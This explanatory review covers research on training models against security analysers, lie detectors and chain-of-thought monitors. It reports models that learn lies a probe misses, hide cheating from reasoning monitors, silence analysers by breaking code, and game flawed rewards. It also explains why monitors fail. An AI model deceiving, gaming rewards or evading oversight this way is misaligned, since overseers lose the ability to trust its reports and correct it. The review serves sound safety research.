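In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) examined whether code that improves on a security signal also improves on a held-out check. They had GPT-5.4-mini write programs for 119 security-sensitive tasks in five languages and revise them over five rounds. They compared four kinds of feedback: CodeQL's findings, a language model's verdict on the source code, model-written tests with expected answers, and their own system, FALCON.

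FALCON judges what a program does. A language model writes scripts that attack the program with hostile inputs, but it doesn't predict the correct result. FALCON runs each script and records an execution trace. It discards any script that itself caused the apparent violation. Fixed rules then decide whether the trace shows a security failure, and a language model judges the traces that the rules can't settle.

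The held-out score was the share of programs that passed the benchmark's own tests of both function and security.

| Feedback | Change in its own secure rate (points) | Change in held-out score (points) | Net change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 | +30 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 | +8 |
| Model judging source code | +16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests | +11.8 | −1.7 | −2 |

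With FALCON, the held-out score rose from 61.34% to 86.55%. The gain with CodeQL was much smaller, but it appeared real in the tests, where it was slightly larger than by CodeQL's own measure. This loop therefore provides no evidence that the model learned to hide flaws from CodeQL.

The source-code judge is more worrying because its own measure improved three times as much as CodeQL's, while the held-out score did not change overall. By the fifth round, six more Python programs passed the held-out tests, but four fewer C++ programs and two fewer Go programs did.

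### Judging code and judging execution

Le and colleagues also measured how accurate different judges were on cases from the same benchmark whose correct verdicts were known.

| Judge | Vulnerable cases flagged | Secure cases flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on source code | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 on execution traces | 99.8% | 24% | 88% |
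| FALCON's fixed rules on execution traces | 97% | 2% | 98% |

These rates probably explain much of what happened in the repair loop. A model that correctly fixed everything CodeQL flagged would still leave about two thirds of the vulnerabilities. A judge that flags half of all secure programs makes the coding model rewrite secure code, and some of those rewrites will break it. The judge in the loop was GPT-5.4-mini, though, so its error rates may have differed from these.

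Le and colleagues argue that a trace is easier to judge than source code. Someone reading source code has to consider every way the program might run, whereas someone judging a trace only has to decide whether one run broke a rule.

The hard part is then finding an input that exposes the flaw. The accuracy figures don't measure this, because the benchmark supplied the inputs. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 attacked programs that GPT-5.4 had written. It exposed an apparent violation in 20% of tasks when asked for one attack, and in 40% when asked for 10 to 20. So if FALCON finds no violation, we know only that the attacks it tried didn't work.

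FALCON also helped less on larger tasks. On 186 tasks that required changing existing software projects, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that met the benchmark's security criteria from 20% to 25%.

### Six rewards under reinforcement learning

Le and colleagues then trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. Half of the reward came from unit tests and half from a security signal. The signal was REAL's static detector, SecCodePRM (a model trained to score the security of code), FALCON, or the average of any two of these. They trained each model three times per signal. The training reward rose in all six settings, but the held-out scores differed widely.

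| Security reward | Held-out score, 3B | Held-out score, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

The nearest untrained baseline comes from Yao and colleagues. Before training, their 3B and 7B models each wrote code that worked and satisfied REAL's detector on 10.98% of the benchmark's 164 held-out tasks. The table uses safety tests instead of the detector, so its scores aren't directly comparable. But a program has to work to count in either measure, and only 28% of the untrained 3B model's programs and 30% of the 7B model's worked. If the two set-ups match closely enough, the untrained models could have scored at most 28% and 30% in the table. In that case, every reward clearly improved the 7B model, but the learned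 reward may have improved the 3B model very little.

Training against a static analyser improved the models, though perhaps by less than its own scores suggest. Yao and colleagues reported 60.37% for their trained 3B model and 61.59% for the 7B, using REAL's detector. Le and colleagues' models trained on the same detector scored 38.75% and 57.13% on the safety tests. The two teams used different training algorithms, which could explain some of the gap.

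At 3B, the training rewards for REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising while their held-out scores eventually fell. Le and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law. Ordinary overfitting to the 655 training tasks could also have contributed, because the held-out tasks were new to the models. However, FALCON held up better after the same amount of training on the same tasks, which suggests that the security reward made a difference. The held-out score combines function and security, so it could have fallen because more programs were vulnerable or because more of them didn't work.

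Averaging the two weaker rewards was no better than using REAL alone. Adding FALCON to either weaker reward helped a great deal, and both combinations also beat FALCON alone, possibly because the signals miss different violations. To save computation, Le and colleagues wrote FALCON's attacks once, before training, and a program received the maximum security score unless one of them exposed a violation. A model could learn to withstand those particular attacks, but a static detector can also examine parts of the program that the attacks never reach.

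Le and colleagues were testing their own method, and the held-out tests run the program, as FALCON does and a static analyser does not. This may have favoured FALCON somewhat, although what a program does when attacked is surely what a developer cares about. Tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a collection of software engineering problems, and found 23 whose tests would accept a wrong solution.

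### Programs that pass because they no longer work

The empty programs in REAL's early experiment did nothing, so they were neither harmful, useful nor evasive. Other methods have produced the same result on a larger scale.

PromSec is a repair method that has a language model rewrite code until the static analyser Bandit reports no problems. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji et al., 2026) tested its output with CodeQL, which had no role in the repairs, and CodeQL rated 98.5% of the programs secure. But 60.0% of them did not work, and only 13.3% passed unit tests that covered both function and security. CodeQL was not much use as a held-out check because it shares Bandit's main weakness. Neither analyser runs the program, so neither detects that it is broken.

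In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) used PromSec with the model DeepSeek-Coder and found 63 working but vulnerable programs that afterwards raised no alerts but no longer worked. In 92% of these cases, the vulnerable code was gone and no other code did its job. The study's models were older and weaker than those in FALCON's repair loop, where functionality mostly held steady or improved.

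### When following the analyser helps

A November 2026 experiment shows more precisely which of an analyser's findings a model can use. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep after every line a model wrote. In one version, when Semgrep raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt, and let the model continue.

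This worked best when the fix was local. One rule requires only swapping the component that reads XML files for a safer version. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Another rule flags code that executes text as if it were part of the program, and avoiding that usually means restructuring the surrounding code. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an older model, solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

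The models sometimes followed alerts they should have ignored. One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The prompt included an instruction to put the task first if a recommendation conflicted with it, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the servers harder to attack only because nobody could reach them. With Semgrep's guidance, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that were both working and safe also fell, from 39% to 29%. A check on behaviour can therefore also mislead if it counts successful attacks and ignores whether the program works.

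Lunghi and colleagues also compared the analysers' verdicts with those of an independent language-model judge on 73 tasks, which the benchmark's creators had chosen partly because analysers flagged the solutions. They tried four analyser-guided methods on three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts increased significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were judged secure increased significantly in only 2. The judge may have missed some real gains, since it was a language model and even two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, but the analysers' results still greatly overstated the benefit.

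### Missed flaws and hidden flaws

Static analysers miss many flaws that nobody has tried to hide, so undetected vulnerabilities don't show that the models learned to hide them. On another benchmark, the analysers that Lunghi and colleagues used flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs that the models wrote without guidance. Dai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that CodeQL had detected 2 of 21 vulnerable programs.

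Lunghi and colleagues label a case "Silenced" if the analyser's alert is gone and the program works but is still insecure. They gave this label to 28 of DeepSeek's 354 cases. They caution that the label doesn't necessarily mean the model hid the vulnerability, because it may have fixed the flaw the analyser found and left another the analyser never detected.

Honest repairs can even make it look as if agents have learned to evade an analyser. Suppose 100 programs are vulnerable and the analyser flags 34 of them, which is CodeQL's rate in Le and colleagues' test. If the model fixes those 34, the analyser flags none of the 66 vulnerable programs that remain. Its true positive rate has fallen from 34% to zero without any concealment. If the model had disguised the 34 flaws instead, the rate would also be zero, but all 100 programs would still be vulnerable. A held-out check would distinguish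 the two cases, as would checking whether the flaws the analyser originally flagged are still there.

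## Language models trained with a lie detector

In the coding experiments, a model earned no more reward for a hidden vulnerability than for a repaired one. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested a case in which harmful conduct earned more. Cundy and Gleave trained language models with a higher reward for a lie than for the truth, provided that a lie detector missed the lie.

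Cundy and Gleave's experiment imitates a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Labellers who can't check every claim may prefer a reassuring falsehood to an awkward truth. Experts would catch more of the lies but are expensive, so a developer might use a lie detector to pick out suspicious answers and send only those to experts. Cundy and Gleave call this SOLiD, short for "scalable oversight via lie detectors".

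### A reward for lies that pass

Researchers used several leading language models to write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation contains facts given to the assistant, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts, so researchers can identify deception without using the detector.

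The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text). It uses the middle layer's activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is a lie. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations. They could catch more lies by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but this also produced more false alarms. At a threshold that caught over 99% of lies, the detector also flagged more than 10% of truthful answers.

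Simulated labellers then chose between the two answers in most of the remaining conversations. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. The chance that a labeller preferred the lie was

e^(reward for the lie) ÷ (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth)),

which is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a caught one. The detector had no other role in training, so a model could learn about it only through these choices.

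### Fixed pairs and the model's own answers

Cundy and Gleave first trained a Llama model to imitate the preferred answers, which gave them a reference model. They then trained it further with one of two methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model only on the fixed pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The model writes no answers during training, so it gets no feedback on lies it might invent.

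Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model on answers it has just written, which researchers call on-policy training. It requires a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the labellers' preferences. The model being trained writes eight answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If seven honest answers score 1 and one undetected lie scores 2, the average is 1.125. The lie is 0.875 above the average and each honest answer is 0.125 below it, so lies of that kind become more common in the next round. If the reward model had given the lie −1, the average would have been 0.75 and the lie would have been 1.75 below it, so training would have made such lies rarer.

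When a model with 8 billion parameters was trained with GRPO, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. When the model was trained with DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 91% of cases.

### Which lies pass

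A simple calculation suggests that the GRPO models did more than respond to how often lies were caught. If the detector caught a share t of lies at random, a lie would earn on average

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns 1, so lying would earn more on average only if t, the share of lies the detector catches, were below one third. The labellers' choices give a similar threshold. If the detector caught lies at random, the labellers would prefer the lie in more than half of the pairs only when it caught fewer than about 38% of lies.

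Cundy and Gleave examined three trained models in detail, using 100 questions for each. The middle columns show what random catches would imply.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Average reward for a lie | Pairs in which labellers preferred the lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

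If the detector had caught a random 57% of lies, honesty would have been a much better strategy than lying. But the model trained with the real detector lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of them scored below the alarm threshold. It had presumably learned which lies the detector misses. Such a lie earns a reward close to 2, however many other lies the detector catches.

The calculation is simplified, because GRPO used the reward model's estimates instead of the actual rewards, and the KL penalty also affected the outcome. But average rewards do seem to be a reasonable guide when a monitor's mistakes are random. In the coding exercise by Wong and colleagues, cheating against a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy earned about 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Training against such monitors produced results broadly in line with these averages.

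If experts checked answers at random, the model would have no pattern to learn, but random checks are inefficient when lies are rare. Suppose that a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can afford 18,000 expert reviews. Random reviews would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. By Cundy and Gleave's estimates, a developer who used the same number of reviews to train a detector and check its alarms could catch 80%. The average reward would then fall to −0.4, as long as the model didn't adapt to the detector. Developers therefore have a good economic reason to use a detector despite the risk that the model will adapt to it.

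The model trained with the 95% detector had a measured lying rate of 8%, compared with about 22% for the original Llama model. This looks benign, although the judge disagreed with people at least that often. One likely reason is that a good detector leaves few undetected lies for the model to learn from. Among the 58,500 pairs in the preference data, a 95% detector misses about 2,900 lies, while a 57% detector misses about 25,000.

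Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model, which they trained on the true rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It generally led to more deception at a given detection rate. When the detector caught 88% of lies, this reward model recognised about 35% of the undetected ones, and the trained model lied about a quarter of the time. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model recognised 55% of the undetected lies, and the trained model lied about 90% of the time. They doubt that the reward model's better recognition fully explains the jump in lying. GRPO may have amplified the difference, since any kind of lie that scores better than the truth becomes more common with each round.

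Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the detector's threshold but still well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught more of these lies by lowering the threshold after training, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

### The KL penalty and the authors' advice

The KL penalty made a large difference when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, models trained with a weak penalty gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time. Deception fell sharply as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

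The penalty helped because it kept the model close to a reference model that was fairly honest. A weak penalty also damaged the writing, and at the weakest setting the answers all followed one template. A developer might notice this without checking whether the answers were true, but at the default setting the answers were varied and fluent.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, training on fixed pairs of responses with DPO, keeping a strong KL penalty tied to a trusted, honest model, and monitoring with additional detectors not used in training. The advice follows from their results, but DPO usually produces worse models than on-policy methods, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using ever weaker KL penalties.

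The additional detectors may also share the first one's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues trained models against only one language-model judge, then tested three others on those models' outputs. The first judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the other three fell by 30 to 34%. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment was limited to one dataset and to labellers who follow a fixed formula, and it didn't measure how useful the answers were. The detector's training data resembled the data it later judged, which developers can't count on. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and a comparison with models of 1 and 3 billion showed no clear effect of size.

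### Larger models

A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), tested much larger models. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that each model moved about the same distance from its reference model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was robust for the Llama models when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

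Larger models were at least as good at learning what labellers would reward. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models showed a stronger preference for undetected lies over honest answers. But the larger models also started out more honest. Before this training, the smallest gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20%. A statistical analysis by Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's deceptiveness and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had similar effects on the outcome. The improvement with size therefore seems to depend partly on starting with an honest model, and a large model that was already deceptive might not follow the same trend.

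Deception also rose less steeply as the detector weakened than in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is mainly because they controlled the KL penalty differently and trained the reward model for less time. The threshold of 70 to 75% is therefore specific to the earlier training set-up.

They also found a problem with how the earlier study measured deception. They had GPT-4o judge 200 answers from a model trained with a 70% detector, once with the 2025 instructions and once with stricter ones that covered misleading omissions. It rated 57.5% of the answers deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter verdict in 28 of them. For the original, untrained model, the gap was much smaller, 23.5% against 30%. Training had made the model's deception harder for GPT-4o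 to recognise with the 2025 instructions, so a held-out check can become less accurate even when it plays no part in training.

### Lies unlike the training examples

The good results at high detection rates depend on training the detector on similar data. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged only 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on other collections of true and false statements, it flagged 3.7 to 14% of honest answers for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. Experts would then have to review so many honest answers that the method would save little money.

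A cheaper version of SOLiD skips the expert review and treats every flagged answer as bad. Cundy and Gleave found signs that this could increase deception when false alarms were common, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce the effect, even when the detector flagged about half of honest answers. The reason is unclear, but they suggest that plainly honest answers may still have received more reward on average than ambiguous ones.

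A more serious weakness appeared when Hollinsworth and colleagues had models write their own deceptive answers. Most of these came from models instructed to deceive, and the detector separated them well from truthful answers. A small share came from models without such instructions. The detector flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. By the earlier formula, a lie that the detector catches 9% of the time earns 1.73 on average, so a model could gain from such lies without learning anything about the detector. However, many of these spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some of the answers the detector missed may have done little to mislead anyone.

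Detectors also struggle with lies that a model has learned through training. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then built 13 models with hidden behaviours that they admitted in their chains of thought but denied in their answers. One kind deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

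Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. For the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought, balanced accuracy fell from 81–85% on prompted lies to 50–65% on lies the models had been trained to tell. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Nobody had trained these models against the detectors, so accuracy fell because the lies were unfamiliar, not because the models had learned to evade detection.

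Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result that Cundy and Gleave had cited as evidence that lie detectors were already very accurate. A probe had reportedly caught at least 95% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After fixing an error in how the released code set the probe's threshold, Cooney and colleagues found that it caught 73.2% of lies. That is close to the detection rate at which GRPO began to produce mostly deceptive models in the 2025 experiment. This rate could be different for another probe and dataset, but a developer shouldn't assume that existing detectors are well above it.

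### When a falsehood earns nothing extra

Training on a probe worked better in a project at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to correct its hallucinations, false claims that it presents as fact. When one probe flagged a claim as possibly false, the model could keep, retract or correct it. The researchers used other probes to reward good retractions and corrections.

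The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. The rest came from the corrections and their effect on what the model wrote next. Without the corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its gain in accuracy did not come simply from making fewer claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded the results and labeled the probes' training data, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

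Prasad and colleagues think they avoided evasion by having the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't change. Wong and colleagues had their probes read the model they were training. In every run where such a probe penalised the model, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and later its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but not the reward hacking.

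Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models still learned to tell lies that it missed, so the frozen copy can't be the whole explanation. The rewards may matter more, because Prasad and colleagues gave Gemma no extra reward for a false claim over a true one, while Cundy and Gleave's labellers preferred a lie whenever the detector missed it.

An experiment in writing biographies by Wong and colleagues supports this explanation. Their reward favoured detail as well as accuracy, and the model learned to score well by adding many details while becoming less accurate. A probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model was trained, and penalties based on the probe did not reduce them. The two projects used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. A strong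 enough monitor could still overcome the incentive. When Wong and colleagues used a more capable language model as the judge, lowered its alarm threshold and included easier tasks, they fully suppressed the hallucinations that the reward had encouraged.

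## Reasoning traces trained against a monitor

A developer who monitors a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating might also penalise the model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. Earlier experiments, reviewed by Zhou and Tao, found that such penalties can remove the evidence of cheating from a model's reasoning while the cheating continues. Zhou and Tao then tested whether a developer could detect this from the monitor's score.

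### Three monitors that passed the same test

In the coding exercise, the model cheated if its answer passed a problem's visible test but failed a hidden one. Without a monitor, it cheated in 98% of its final answers.

Two of the monitors measured how early the model committed to its answer. Zhou and Tao cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer from that point four times, and measured commitment as the fraction of those answers that matched its eventual answer. One monitor combined five cut-off points, and the other used one a quarter of the way through. The rationale for both was that a cheat is available almost at once, whereas an honest solution has to be worked out. The third monitor was a probe that read the model's activations.

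Before training, Zhou and Tao tested each monitor on 256 answers from an unmonitored model, half of them cheats. They measured how often the monitor ranked a random cheat as more suspicious than a random non-cheating answer. Guessing would score 50%. A fourth monitor, a language model that read both the reasoning and the code, scored 50.5%, so they dropped it. The other three passed, and they trained the model three times against each.

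| Monitor | Correct rankings before training | Cheating after training, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 77.5% | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Commitment at five points | 75.1% | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Commitment at one point | 73.2% | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The median commitment score was zero in all six runs against the commitment monitors, and the average was no better a guide to cheating. Among the three runs with a single cut-off point, the one with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.02, and the other two had 0.13 and 0.15.

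Even in the best run, the model cheated in 9% of its answers, solved the problem in 34%, and failed the visible test in the rest. The low rates of cheating don't seem to be merely the result of the model getting worse at programming. In the three runs with little cheating, 70 to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with about 3% at most in the other runs. Zhou and Tao also read 90 of the failed programs and judged 88 to be genuine attempts. But with more training, the model might have turned to cheating in these runs too. Every run began with a mixture of honest answers and cheats, and in one the model switched to cheating only at step 96 of 120.

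### Why the test before training was not enough

The probe failed because Zhou and Tao tested it at the end of the model's code, but their training software read it after a short added exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully. At that position, the score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, so the model was training with almost no monitor. Anyone watching the score would have seen no sign of cheating. Running some known cheats through the training software first would probably have exposed the mistake.

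The commitment monitors did not have this fault. The test had shown that early commitment and cheating went together in a model that nobody had penalised for committing early. Once there was a penalty, the model could change when it committed without changing whether it cheated.

The training set-up also made a low score easy to reach. The penalty applied only to answers in which the model committed earlier than the average of eight answers to the same problem, so it always pushed towards later commitment. The KL penalty was also very weak, and earlier work with a similar exercise had found more honesty when both penalties were stronger. Three runs per monitor are also too few to show which monitor is better. Even if all three of one monitor's runs had ended in cheating and none of another's had, a split that extreme would happen by chance one time in ten.

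Wong and colleagues, whose model wrote no chain of thought, found that more capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict improved one judge's accuracy at the end of training and reduced another's. A developer would therefore learn more about a monitor from a short trial run checked with hidden tests than from a longer test on old answers.

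### When the monitor reads the reasoning directly

The commitment monitors never assessed the content of the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used a more ordinary monitor, a language model that read the chain of thought and judged whether the model being trained was cheating. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks, each with a flawed reward. The coding task had two visible tests and a hidden one. The mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled, even a trivial one, earned the reward.

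They trained some models on the task reward alone and gave others an additional reward when the monitor found nothing wrong.

| Task | Cheating, task reward only | Monitor's accuracy | Cheating, monitor reward added | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Mathematics | 99% | 32% | 97% | 6% |
| Lean | 85% | 16% | 98% | 1% |

With the monitor reward, 28% of answers were honest in coding, 3% in mathematics and 2% in Lean. The monitor was about as accurate as if it had called every answer honest, so it had become nearly useless. In coding, the monitor reward did reduce cheating somewhat. Cheating fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then rose again as the monitor stopped catching it. A developer who stopped checking the model's behaviour at step 400 would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even with a good held-out check.

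Anwar and colleagues made cheating likely by first training the coding model on some examples of it and by including hints in the instructions for the mathematics task. Their results therefore show what happens to the reasoning once a model cheats, but are little evidence of how often models start cheating. Surprisingly, in mathematics and Lean, the monitor was wrong most of the time even for models that had not been rewarded for satisfying it.

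### Reasoning that changes with no monitor on it

As a precaution, OpenAI proposed in 2025 to train models only against monitors that see their outputs and not their reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, found two ways the reasoning can still come to hide bad behaviour. One is that a model trained to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too.

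A model writes its reasoning before its output, and the reasoning affects the output, so training that rewards an output also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought mention a forbidden shortcut. Outputs that follow those chains pass an output monitor 60% of the time, and outputs that follow the rest pass 80% of the time. The average is 70%, so chains that don't mention the shortcut do better than average and become more common, even though the monitor scores only the outputs.

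The paper introduces a remedy for each problem. Together, the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training, so developers can at least reduce the spillover. Developers also have to keep the reasoning out of the reward, and some have included it by accident.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models without a monitor. They built three tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. In one, the model was told to stay under a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to score two responses that people had liked equally but was rewarded for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was told to write correct code but was rewarded only if the code passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained a second copy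 of each model on a reward that matched the instructions.

Across three models and three tasks, the models with the wrong reward cheated in 87% of answers on average, and the comparison models in 5%. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In their chains of thought, the models mostly still discussed the task as the instructions described it. On the length task, for example, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as much. A stronger monitor helped a little on the length and coding tasks and not at all on the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

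The reward gave the models no reason to hide what they were doing or to mention it, so it would be a stretch to call this evasion. Contradictory instructions were not essential, since the monitor did about as badly on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. There was no cheating to detect before the models began to cheat, and so no earlier detection rate to compare with. The finding is therefore better described as cheating that never shows up in the reasoning than as the degrading monitorability of the paper's title. Some coding runs are an exception, because the reasoning there shrank to a few words.

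Yan and Hewitt addressed this by telling the model what it was being rewarded for. After a first round of training, they showed a language model sample answers with their rewards and had it guess what was being rewarded. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model with that guess in half of its prompts, so that it would learn to mention the reward in its reasoning. Detection rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also increased, including some on models trained with the correct reward.

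The models still cheated in 79% of their answers, though a monitor could recognise the cheating. Most of the small decline came from one model on one task. A developer would be much better off if they acted on the monitor's alarms, but no safer than before if they took readable reasoning as a sign of good conduct.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues tried a reward that doesn't mention cheating at all. It measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer, and each answer earns

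ln p(answer given its own reasoning) − ln (average p(answer given each chain of thought)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The average covers all the chains of thought, including the answer's own.

With two chains, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the reward is

ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47.

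If the answer were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would have made no difference. With two chains, the reward can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Anwar and colleagues used 16, which raises the limit to about 2.77. They also divided the result by the answer's length, so that long answers had no advantage.

The average of this quantity over many answers estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can't help a monitor unless this information is above zero. They also show that even an ideal monitor gains at most √(2I) in accuracy over one that sees only the prompt, where I is the information that the reasoning carries about whether an answer cheats. If I is 0.005, for example, the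 gain is at most 10 percentage points.

The reward doesn't target I directly, because that would require knowing which answers cheat. Instead, it targets a total:

information about the output = information about whether it cheats + information about everything else in it.

Training could raise the total by increasing only the second part. For example, a chain of thought that specified a program's variable names would make the program easier to predict without revealing whether it cheated. The hope is that reasoning that helps predict an output will usually help predict the parts that matter.

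When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task and monitor rewards in the three flawed tasks, cheating ended at 12% in coding, 1% in mathematics and 26% in Lean. The monitor's accuracy was 89%, 94% and 51% respectively. In coding, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 25% to 71%. The monitor reward probably did much to limit cheating here, since it can discourage cheating only while the monitor can still recognise it. The results were weakest in Lean, where a comparison reward that used the correct labels reduced cheating to 6% and raised the monitor's accuracy to 81%.

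### Repairing models that had learned to hide cheating

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used the same kind of reward on models whose reasoning had already become uninformative, but without a task reward or a monitor. The training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought. A constraint limited how much the outputs following a given piece of reasoning could change, which discourages a model from giving old phrases new, private meanings.

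One of the damaged models had learned to cheat on coding problems while satisfying a monitor. The researchers chose it because it cheated more than the other two they had trained.

| | Damaged model | Information reward with constraint | Information reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Answers that passed every test | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheats the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
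| Other answers it flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

At these rates, the number of cheats the monitor missed per 1,000 answers fell from about 851 to 167 with the constraint, while the number of alarms rose from about 16 to 128. Someone who counted only alarms would have concluded that the model was getting much worse. Without the constraint, the model cheated even less, but about two thirds of its programs failed.

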